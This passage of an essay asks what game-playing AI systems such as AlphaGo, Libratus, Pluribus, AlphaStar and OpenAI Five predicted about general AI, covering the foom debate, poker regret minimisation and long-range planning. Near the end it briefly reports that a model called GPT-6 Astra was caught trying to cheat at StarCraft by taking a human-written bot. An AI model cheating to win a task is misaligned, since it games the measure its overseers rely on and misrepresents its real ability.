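The short training times are misleading when compared with a human career. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. AlphaZero trained at chess for four hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes AlphaZero as an algorithm that needs the rules of a two-player strategy game and "copious hardware". But in 2020 an open-source program called KataGo reduced the computing needed by a factor of 40, and Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing, with a language model to help write the code, can now do what cost DeepMind millions.

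AlphaZero is good evidence that the method worked beyond Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go. Brundage had already written in 2016 that AI had made much more progress on general approaches for building narrow systems than on general approaches for building general ones.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden progress

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether a single AI project might "foom", or grow in ability so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into design could produce such a jump. Hanson expected AI to need a large stock of knowledge and specialised parts, which many firms would build and trade with each other, so that no firm would get far ahead.

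During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that events had followed his side of the debate. He wrote that one company with one big insight had passed all its rivals and, as far as he knew, had bought nothing from the makers of commercial Go programs. AlphaGo played Lee only five months after it played Fan Hui. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that it had taken five months to get from the first landing to overpopulation.

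He also argued that a close match was unlikely because human skill covers only a narrow range, which an improving AI crosses quickly. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the stage at which a machine is mostly superhuman but still beatable might last longer than he had thought. The time programs take to cross the human range seems to vary by game. Chess programs took well over a decade to get from master level to beating the champion, whereas Go programs went from strong amateur to beating Lee Sedol in about two years.

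AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a better argument against Hanson, who had counted accumulated human knowledge as an obstacle to sudden gains. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better for it. The design had also become simpler. He agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but thought that if Hanson was right, progress even in narrow AI should have looked slower and more piecemeal. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

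Hanson replied that computing had always had simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and nobody concludes that a few more of them will run an economy. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. Since a general AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's, he thought the best evidence would be how complex the broadest systems were. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

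The later evidence favours Yudkowsky on this point. Language models are the broadest AI systems so far, and their builders did not assemble them from separate parts for translation, programming and law. They use the transformer, a type of neural network that Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls "extremely powerful, very general" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He notes that the same design can learn from text, audio or video. Hanson's supporters can answer that a trained model, with its billions of adjusted numbers, is very complex. But training produced that complexity from a fairly simple design, as Yudkowsky had said could happen.

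Yudkowsky reviewed the debate in late 2021. He wrote that it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a system needed to begin generalising, and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He again argued that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's view than his own old position was. In 2008 he had thought that fast gains would require an AI to improve itself, but they had arrived without that, and he now found it more plausible that AI would spend some time at high levels of ability short of superintelligence.

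Hanson's forecast that no firm would get far ahead has held up better. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so AlphaGo's lead over every other Go program was a poor guide to how far one company would lead in general AI. Hanson was less accurate about how the work would be organised, because each of these companies trains its own general model instead of buying specialised parts from many others. Yudkowsky's larger claim was about a later stage, when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so the competition up to 2026 cannot settle it.

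### Crowded and neglected fields

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that could learn Atari games from about two hours of play. Its average score was about 2.7 times the previous best with that amount of play. Yudkowsky thought that such a leap, in a line of research DeepMind had taken seriously, contradicted Christiano's view that AI progress would be gradual.

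Christiano argued that when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, most of the progress does not come in giant jumps. He also argued that many people usually work on problems worth a lot of money. Learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value and few people had tried it, so a jump there did not surprise him much. He guessed that efficiency on the task had improved about fourfold one year, twofold the next, and fourfold or more with EfficientZero. He also noted that combining two published methods would already have beaten the record.

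Before AlphaGo, computer Go was a neglected field in which small teams worked with little money. Then a rich company arrived with many researchers and a cluster of processors. A jump in performance was likely under those conditions, and it is weak evidence about progress in fields where rich companies already compete.

Yudkowsky replied that world-changing AI might also come from work in an area that others had ignored for a couple of years. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and said big applications from clever insights in uncrowded fields would count against his view.

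The development of today's general models fits his account better than the history of Go does. Several large companies were competing to build these models by the time they became valuable, and no developer emerged from a neglected area of research with a decisive lead. Progress that is gradual in this sense can still be very fast, because competitors can all improve quickly without any of them pulling far ahead.

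### Go as a convenient problem

In 2017 Karpathy listed seven features that made Go unusually convenient for AI. The table compares each one with an accountant's work, which he has since used as an example of what he wanted AI to do.

| Go | Accountancy |
|---|---|
| The rules involve no chance | Customers may pay late or go bankrupt |
| Both players see everything | Records may be missing or false |
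| Each move is one of a fixed set | An accountant can write any email or ask any question |
| A computer can simulate the game perfectly | No program can simulate a firm and everyone it deals with |
| A game takes about 200 moves | The work continues all year |
| The result is clear and quick to obtain, so a program can play millions of games | An error may come to light only in a later audit |
| Large collections of expert games exist | Much expert work leaves no public record |

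AlphaGo Zero, a few months later, removed the need for human games but relied even more on the other conveniences, since nobody could play 4.9 million games without a fast and perfect simulator. MuZero had to learn how each game worked, but it still needed somewhere to practise billions of times. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of objection. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that people had the same advantages and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. That is a fair point about the speed of learning within Go, but it does not show how a program could get as much practice at a job like accountancy.

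Karpathy had encountered that difficulty at OpenAI, where he worked on a program that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, as part of a project called Universe. A program that starts by pressing keys at random almost never completes a useful task, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. He told Patel that the field's concentration on games in those years was "a misstep" and that his own project had come far too early. People now successfully train agents to use computers, but they start with a language model that can already recognize a web page and interpret its text.

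Language models gained broad ability by starting from human knowledge. No simulator of the world was available, but the internet held an enormous record of people describing the world and working through problems. Karpathy thinks that language models learn both facts and general problem-solving procedures by predicting human text. Since then, training has usually begun with imitation of people and continued with practice for rewards, as it did for the AlphaGo of 2016. AlphaGo Zero had done better without human knowledge, so anyone who took it as the model for general AI would have expected human data to be unnecessary.

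Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage asked whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant with a strong command of language, trained partly on the company's massive collections of data. He found the question hard to answer. AlphaGo could not have helped him much, because its success depended on features of Go that conversation lacks, and the later assistants learned their language from text.

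### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that people misread results like AlphaGo's because they judge AI the way they judge other people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, it is reasonable to ask them how to pay for the bus as well. Brooks (2017) calls this generalising from performance to competence and argues that it fails for AI. A program of that time could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not say what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. He had already made the argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), before AlphaGo's first win.

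Brooks added that a good human player adapts to a small change in the rules, whereas AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made much the same point to Johnson in 2016, in the article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. She said that AlphaGo could not generalise "even to games similar to Go but with different rules", and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. Both were right about AlphaGo, so its victory gave almost no support to the claim that the system was broadly intelligent.

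More broadly, Brooks claimed in September 2017 that every new machine learning problem required special code, special training data and a custom design. But three months later AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one design. Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models have gone far beyond that, and one wrote the tree-search code for Jang's version of AlphaGo. They can also answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees. He had good evidence that the AI systems of 2017 were narrow, but he could not infer from it how long they would stay narrow.

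His warning is harder to apply to language models, because good performance at one task is now some evidence of ability at others. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used it to argue against what he saw as inflated expectations of these models, and quoted Brooks's view that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. A job contains many tasks, and a model may do most of them well but fail at one that any human employee could manage. For example, Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but that he could not tell one something and expect it to remember.

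## What did poker programs predict about strategy under hidden information?

A chess player can ignore how the game reached the current position, because everything that matters is on the board, but a poker player has to consider the earlier play. A large bet may mean a strong hand or a bluff, and which is more likely depends on how the bettor would have played all the other hands they might hold. In a public question-and-answer session, Sandholm and Brown (2017, *Science AMA Series*) gave this as the main reason poker needed completely different techniques from chess and Go.

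Hidden cards and bluffing also made poker look more like business or war. Two companies negotiating a price do not know each other's limits, and either may bluff about being ready to walk away. A full poker table has several opponents, as most markets do. In *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*, Kahn (2019) judged poker much closer to most real decisions than chess or Go.

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared cards, over four rounds of betting. In the no-limit version, a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Even with two players, this version has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to examine them all.

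### Learning from regret

The poker programs were built around the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players alternate seats. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick at random, with an equal chance of each option.

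Libratus and Pluribus computed their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. The algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, for every action. After each game, it adds what the action would have earned minus what the current strategy earned on average. A rule called regret matching then produces a new strategy, which drops any action whose total is zero or negative and plays the others in proportion to their totals.

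Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A program begins by playing at random, and its opponent plays scissors, then paper, then rock.

| Game | Program's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent | What rock, paper, scissors would earn | Program's average | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Scissors | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
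| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | −1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After the first game only rock has positive regret, so the program always plays rock in the second and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 more than rock did, and scissors 2 more. The total regrets become 1 for rock, 0 for paper and 2 for scissors, so in the third game the program plays rock with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. After that game the totals are equal, and the program goes back to playing each option with probability one third.

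These three moves happen to level the totals quickly. In self-play the opponent is learning too, and the two strategies may keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors, but their average over all the games approaches the equilibrium.

Poker has many decisions in each hand, so the algorithm keeps separate totals for each one:

1. It plays a simulated hand against itself, using its current strategy for every player.
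2. It picks one player and returns to each of that player's decisions, working out what every other available action would have earned. It can do this because it knows all the players' strategies.
3. It adds the differences to the regret totals for those decisions.
4. It makes the actions with more regret more likely, then plays another hand and updates a different player.

"Counterfactual" refers to the actions in step 2 that the player did not take. According to Brown and Sandholm, examining these actions is one way this algorithm differs from the self-play behind the Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs.

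### Where the bluffs come from

A simplified hand shows why such a program bluffs. A player is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose. The pot contains $100, and the player can bet another $100 or not. If the player bets, the opponent can call or fold.

If the player never bluffs, the opponent will fold to every bet, and the player collects $100 half the time, an average of $50. If the player bets every time, the opponent will always call, and the player gains $200 half the time and loses $100 half the time, again an average of $50. But if the player bluffs with half of the losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff. Calling then costs the opponent $100 two times in three and gains $200 one time in three, so it is no better than folding. The player now averages $75 whether the opponent calls or folds.

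A program reaches this mixture by tracking regret, which is how much more it would have won by playing differently. While the opponent folds to every bet, each losing hand the program gives up could have earned $100 as a bluff, so its regret for not bluffing grows. Once the program bluffs too often, the opponent's regret for folding grows, and the opponent starts to call. Sandholm said in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer* (Eadicicco, 2017) that "bluffing is not really programmed in."

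Libratus never used information about its opponents' cards, even when they showed them, or about how long they took to decide. It could still call a bluff successfully without detecting a lie. Rowe and Skalnes (2019) explain in *Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises* that it calculated how often calling was profitable in that situation and called that often. Its skill with bluffs was therefore poor evidence that it understood other minds or had any broader intelligence.

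### Libratus and Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm began by shrinking the game. Libratus treated bets of $100 and $101 as the same and grouped similar hands, which reduced 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round to 1.25 million. They then used regret minimisation on this smaller game to produce a rough plan, which they called the blueprint.

From the third betting round on, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for the hand in progress, and it recomputed that strategy whenever an opponent bet an amount its plan didn't include. Each night it also computed responses to bet sizes the professionals had used heavily that day, so their search for weaknesses helped determine which parts of its strategy were repaired.

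The calculation during play made a large difference. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 0.8 big blinds per hundred hands, which was within the margin of error, and the version with live calculation won by 6.3. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

With six players, calculating to the end of a hand takes too long. Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and then assumed each player might continue in one of four ways: by following the blueprint, or by leaning towards folding, calling or raising. This discouraged predictable play, because at least one of the four would exploit it.

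| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Human opponents | Four specialists in the two-player game | Thirteen professionals, five at a time |
| Hands | 120,000 over 20 days | 10,000 over 12 days |
| Average win per hundred hands | 14.7 big blinds | 4.8 big blinds |
| Chance of so good a result by luck alone | 0.02% | 2.8% |
| Computing used in training | About 15 million core-hours | 12,400 core-hours |

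Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips. Its predecessor, Claudico, had lost to professionals in 2015, and Sandholm told Eadicicco that he had given Libratus a 50–50 chance of winning. For anyone who shared those odds, the win could at most double the probability they gave to a larger claim about AI.

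The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its winning margin of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands had a standard error of 2.5. In a second test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. The copies won by 3.2 big blinds per hundred overall, but their lead over Ferguson was small enough to have been luck.

Pluribus played a harder game than Libratus but trained on about a twelve-hundredth of the computing. At the price that gives $144 for Pluribus, training Libratus would have cost about $174,000. In two and a half years, better algorithms had greatly reduced the computing needed for strategic calculation. This is good evidence of fast progress on this kind of problem, but little evidence about the rest of AI.

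### What people said would come next

After the Libratus match, Frank Pfenning, who headed Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, said business negotiation, military strategy, cybersecurity and medical treatment could benefit. He asked people to imagine a smartphone that could negotiate the best price on a new car. Sandholm told Eadicicco that companies now had a strong reason to start using this kind of AI in their dealings with others.

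The Pluribus result led to similar forecasts. Brown told Kahn that the work could apply to "countless scenarios", but that neither he nor Facebook, his other employer, had immediate plans to sell it. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* suggested that candidates in a crowded presidential race might use such a program to divide their advertising money.

Sandholm and Brown had been more careful in December 2017. They expected the research to eventually reach negotiation, security, auctions, military planning and finance, but said that for some of these "it could be 10 years or it could be 50". They thought the main difficulty would be turning a real situation into a model with clearly defined actions and payoffs. The shorter period ends in December 2027, so their forecast has not yet failed.

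Sandholm founded two companies to use the technology, both with exclusive licences to his laboratory's work. Strategy Robot handles defence and intelligence, and Strategic Machine covers poker, other games, business and medicine. Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* reports that the poker-specific code written with Facebook may not be used for defence work.

### What has followed

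The clearest sign of demand came from defence. In August 2018 Strategy Robot received a two-year contract with the US Army worth up to $10 million, according to iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military*, and it had at least one other government contract. An Air Force contract description on HigherGov, a procurement database, mentions the company's earlier work on an Air Force planning problem. By 2020 Carnegie Mellon University was writing that Strategy Robot "develops and fields" products.

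None of these accounts reports whether the software improved a plan or beat the methods that officers already used. The Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*, a later profile written for a prize he won, describes the company's aims but gives no results. Sandholm has declined to discuss specific projects, and military customers often keep such results secret, so the lack of reported results is only weak evidence that the software failed. The contracts show that the armed forces thought the method was worth paying for, but not that it worked.

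The best public case comes from finance. In 2022 Martin Schmid and two colleagues founded EquiLibre Technologies in Prague. Schmid had helped write DeepStack, a rival to Libratus that beat professionals at around the same time. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that EquiLibre had agreed to work exclusively with Tower Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York. Creandum, an investor in EquiLibre, states in *AI trading using reinforcement learning* that the company's models trade billions of dollars a day.

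That is real use outside games, but a large volume of trading does not show that the trading is profitable, and an investor has reason to be enthusiastic. The methods also needed much new work. siliconindia's *Google DeepMind alumni unveils tower research algorithms with advanced AI Poker* quotes Schmid as saying that markets are so much noisier that nobody can "naively apply" the learning algorithms that succeed at games. Tower's chief investment officer described the approach as deep reinforcement learning, so EquiLibre is better evidence for that broad family of methods than for the particular algorithm in Libratus.

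Security agencies were using game theory before any program beat poker professionals. *Game Theory That Defeats Terrorists* (Peck, 2013) describes ARMOR, software that helped the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service randomise their patrols. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign 10 marshals to 100 flights, and if the schedule always protected the most likely targets, an attacker could work out which flights to choose. ARMOR supports the idea that calculated unpredictability is useful, but it did not come from Libratus.

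The same caution applies to two of Sandholm's other successes. His algorithm has matched donors with patients in the US national kidney exchange since 2010, seven years before the Libratus match. His advertising company, Optimized Markets, also predates the match, which it helped sponsor.

The public evidence on negotiation, business strategy and medical treatment is mostly statements of intent. A 2023 biography of Sandholm from AMMCS, a mathematics conference, lists all three among Strategic Machine's applications, along with political campaigns and auctions. It mentions no customers or results, and the list is close to the one people gave in 2017. Brown left poker and later worked on Cicero, a program that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy, and on reasoning models at OpenAI.

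### Why poker was easier than it looked

The cards are the only hidden information in poker. Both players know the rules, the legal bets, the chance of each card and what every outcome is worth. Libratus could therefore simulate hands and calculate the regret for each choice. By contrast, nobody can list all the options in a negotiation over a car, where the buyer might offer cash, ask for free winter tyres or leave and come back on Saturday. The buyer also doesn't know how much the dealer wants to sell the car. Both sides can gain from a sale, so a strategy that only guarantees not to lose is of little use.

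Rowe and Skalnes, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reached a similar conclusion about military planning. They were enthusiastic about Libratus and sketched a naval game in which ships search for each other and lay mines and decoys. But they thought the method would work only where someone had clearly defined the actions, goals and setting. A program might find that the best strategy was to surround its ship with mines and sail in circles, which could win the game but be useless at sea. Someone would then have to identify what the game left out, which the program could not do, and correct it.

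Adding players also weakens the mathematical guarantees. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players on a clock face, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is 1, 5 and 9. If one player picks 12 from the first equilibrium and another picks 1 from the second, they end up side by side, though each has followed an equilibrium. This cannot happen in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Pluribus had no such guarantee at a six-player table, and Brown and Sandholm could show only by experiment that it played well.

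Still, the programs did settle whether a machine could calculate during play in an imperfect-information game as large as no-limit hold'em without leaving openings for a clever opponent. Ordinary tree search fails in such games, and the question was open before 2017. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus's method in a small version of poker, where they could measure exactly how much a perfect opponent would win. Calculating during play cut that amount from 146.5 big blinds per hundred hands to 11.9. The match against professionals then showed that the approach worked at full size.

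## What did the StarCraft and Dota results predict about long-range planning?

A game of StarCraft II or Dota 2 takes thousands of decisions, compared with a few in a hand of poker, and the benefit of an early decision may come only much later. For example, a StarCraft player who spends resources on extra workers has a smaller army for a few minutes but a richer economy afterwards. Both games run in real time and show players only what their own side can see. In Dota, the five players on a team must also coordinate their attacks.

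StarCraft and Dota also give players far more options than board games do. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Dota games are also longer, at about 20,000 steps compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

OpenAI (2018) hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". It said it would ultimately measure the Dota program's success by its application to real-world tasks. DeepMind thought that AlphaStar's way of handling long sequences could help with weather prediction, climate modelling and language.

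### How AlphaStar learned

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the training of the final version:

1. A neural network studied 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, learning to predict each player's next action. It also learned to follow particular openings, which the team defined by the first 20 buildings and units a player made.
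2. The team made twelve copies of the trained networks and had them improve through reinforcement learning in a "league". Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone.
3. The other nine were exploiters. Three played only against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses, and six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.
4. The league regularly saved frozen copies of its members as extra opponents. After 44 days it had created almost 900 players.

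Main agents played half their games against past players, and faced the hardest ones most often. In a simple version of the rule, an agent plays each past player in proportion to its chance of losing to that player. If it beats one 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, it plays the second five times as often. Playing past players stops the agent from forgetting how to beat an old strategy while it learns to beat a new one.

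AlphaStar depended heavily on human examples for its long-range strategy, whereas AlphaGo Zero had discovered Go strategy without any. An agent early in training that has learned to fight with ground units will usually lose if it tries aircraft, because it has to build them and then use them well before they help, so trial and error steers it away from them. In the team's smaller experiments, a version without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent. The version with all the human data reached 1,540.

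### Was AlphaStar superhuman?

| Date | Opponent | Conditions | Result for AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch, not playing his usual race | Could see all visible units on the map at once | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a top professional | The same | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa, live | Had to move a camera; seven days of training | Lost 1–0 |
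| Summer 2019 | Ranked players on the official server | Camera and tighter limits on actions | Won 61 of the final version's 90 games |

AlphaStar did not meet the definition of superhuman used here, because it was not reliably better than the best players. At the time, the AI researcher Jon Dodge called it essentially superhuman in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, and said he had expected that to take perhaps another couple of years. Dave Churchill, who also works on game-playing AI, answered that it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". Korzekwa (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, dated superhuman StarCraft to 2018, the year of AlphaStar's private wins.

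Korzekwa's own earlier work shows that those private wins are the weakest basis for the claim. DeepMind had pointed out that AlphaStar averaged fewer actions a minute than MaNa, 277 against 390. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found that, in the game he examined most closely, MaNa's fastest bursts came early, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle and none of its actions were wasted. Korzekwa found 14 occasions in combat when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute for five seconds. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and he found no clear case of one exceeding 450. He thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though he could not prove it.

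AlphaStar also didn't need to spend actions looking around. Human players see only one part of the map in detail at a time and must keep moving the camera, which makes it hard to fight in two places at once.

For the summer games, DeepMind gave the program a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who had helped set the limits, said its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". Vinyals and colleagues also tested how changing the action limit affected the program's rating. Halving the limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered it to 1,392, possibly because the program then focused on learning fine control at the expense of strategy. These tests were against other programs, so the results may not hold against people.

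AlphaStar's high ranking came from these fairer games, but it won only 60% of them with two of the three races. Its opponents did not know who they were facing, and few had a chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure whether someone could exploit its weaknesses by playing it repeatedly.

Canaan and colleagues (2019) argue that no game can offer a fair comparison between people and AI, because AI systems differ too much from people and from each other. That seems right for comparing general intelligence, but researchers can still test who wins under particular limits, as long as they state those limits with the result.

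The timing of AlphaStar's win was only a mild surprise. Early in 2017, Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018 (*Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, 2018). AlphaStar did so less than three weeks before that deadline. As with Libratus, a win at even odds is limited evidence for any larger claim about AI.

### How OpenAI Five reached the top

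OpenAI Five learned without records of human games. Five copies of one network each controlled a character, or "hero", and could not send each other messages. Early in training, each hero's reward depended mostly on its own success. OpenAI gradually shifted this to the average of all five heroes' rewards, so that a hero could earn reward by sacrificing itself for the others.

In August 2018 the program lost two games at The International, Dota's world championship event. It stayed competitive for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. It then lost the first game to "high-level strategic pushes by human players", according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).

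The version that beat the world champions, OG, eight months later was trained with eight times as much computation as the August version and beat it in 99.9% of games. OpenAI (2019) puts its total experience at about 45,000 years of Dota, whereas a professional who played eight hours a day for 15 years would have five years.

That experience covered a reduced version of Dota with only 17 heroes. OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25, and after several weeks the program played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, well short of professional standard. Hand-written rules also decided which items the heroes bought and controlled the courier that delivered them. OpenAI Five therefore showed superhuman play at a restricted version of Dota. Its result is stronger than AlphaStar's because it beat the champions, but weaker because AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft.

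### Plans or habits?

OpenAI's researchers had expected long games to require new algorithms, such as ones that break a task into smaller goals. They found that an existing algorithm worked if they ran it at a large enough scale. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning" without fundamental advances.

The evidence concerns how much weight the program gave to distant rewards. Training multiplies the value of a reward by a number γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every 0.133-second step the program has to wait for it. A reward five minutes away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.998, and half as much when γ is 0.9997.

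Berner and colleagues define the program's time horizon as

horizon = 0.133 seconds ÷ (1 − γ)

which gives about a minute for the first value of γ and over seven minutes for the second. They took a skilled version of the program with a horizon of three minutes and trained it further with different horizons. Longer ones made it win more often, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. The program could evidently learn actions that pay off that much later.

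However, learning such actions is different from working out a plan. Neither program used tree search during a game. Each used a network to choose its next action from what it had seen so far, and training had reinforced actions that tended to lead to a win. Similarly, a chess player who has memorised an opening can benefit from it twenty moves later without having calculated anything. A network might still do something like looking ahead in its internal calculations, so the lack of explicit search doesn't show that the programs weren't planning. Unfamiliar tactics are a better test, because a program that plans can work out a reply, while one that relies on learned habits may not have one.

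MaNa's win over AlphaStar in January 2019 is weaker evidence of a failure on this test than it looks. He exploited what Korzekwa calls a blatant failure to manage its units sensibly, but this version had trained for half as long as the one that beat him in December and also had to control a camera. Korzekwa suspects those two handicaps mattered more than any flaw AlphaStar had had all along.

The summer games provide better evidence. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post by a long-time StarCraft viewer, describes a game in which AlphaStar trapped its new units behind its own factories. It destroyed one of the factories, which it could have lifted out of the way, and began rebuilding it before the units could get out. The post argues that AlphaStar had a few solid openings and superb control but no good answer to strategies that had not come up in its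 league. As Zerg, it relied on early attacks that were easy to stop if the opponent expected them. When playing the other two races, it had therefore never practised against a Zerg opponent who built up for a long game, and it did worse against human Zerg players.

DeepMind's experiments support a milder version of this criticism. The team trained separate opponents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents beat more of these opponents as training went on, so what they learned extended to some play they had never faced.

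OpenAI Five's record is also mixed. OG chose an unusual line-up aimed at the program's supposed weaknesses and still lost, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. The program could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. But ONE Esports reported that when OpenAI opened it to the public, one team beat it ten times in a row, nearly a quarter of its 42 defeats. The team relied on split-pushing, or attacking in several places at once while avoiding one big battle. A human team would probably have changed its approach after the second or third loss, but OpenAI Five learned only from games against itself.

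GamesBeat reported that OpenAI planned to use the public games to study how much its Dota program relied on large-scale decisions and how much on "snap judgment and opportunistic plays". After the OG match, Packt Hub (2019) reprinted a comment that compared the program to an insect, with instincts that could handle unexpected events but no ability to learn new skills quickly.

The comparison fits both programs fairly well. They had flexible habits that covered a huge range of situations and produced benefits many minutes later, but they were poor at inventing a response when those habits failed. The 2019 post also claims that known reinforcement learning methods could never produce real reasoning about causes. AlphaStar's mistakes don't prove this, because a larger network or different training might have removed them.

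The results supported a limited claim about long-range planning, that existing algorithms could overcome long delays between action and reward, provided that a program could practise for thousands of years. OpenAI admitted that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". Berner and colleagues also narrowed the hope of 2018 in their full paper, suggesting that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. Running a company or a research project does not fit that description.

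### What came of the two programs

OpenAI retired its program from competition two days after the win over OG. The clearest use of the work outside games was a robot hand that learned to turn a block in its fingers. OpenAI trained the hand entirely in simulation with Rapid, the software it also used to train the Dota program. That is a modest success by the test OpenAI set in 2018, because OpenAI reused the training software but not the Dota program's strategic skill. AlphaStar has no comparable public record of use outside StarCraft.

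Several researchers from these projects went on to lead work on language models. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led AlphaStar, became a technical lead of Google's Gemini models, and Jakub Pachocki, of the Dota team, became OpenAI's chief scientist. Their careers show that the projects attracted or trained capable researchers, but they aren't evidence of whether the StarCraft or Dota programs learned anything useful outside the games.

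As of December 2026, no machine is publicly known to have clearly beaten the best StarCraft II professionals under human-like limits. AlphaStar came closest in November 2019, when it reportedly won four of five exhibition games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion. Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment, and another player at the same event reportedly won seven of ten games against AlphaStar. Serral won a record third world title in 2025, according to Esports World Cup's *StarCraft II At EWC 25 Champion* (2025).

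Gwern.net's *‘AlphaStar’ directory* lists two further StarCraft II programs from 2020 and a 2023 project on learning from recorded games. Language models have tried StarCraft too. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to get ahead by taking a human-written bot.

The lack of an AI victory over the very best StarCraft players is weak evidence that the game is still too hard for AI. DeepMind declared its challenge complete in 2019, and David Silver, who co-led the project, said the lab "may rest at this point" without trying to reach that level. A company with AlphaStar's budget and seven more years of progress to draw on might well succeed if it tried. Dota is also unfinished, since OpenAI never played the champions with all 117 heroes available.

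## How accurate were surveys that asked experts about games and general AI together?

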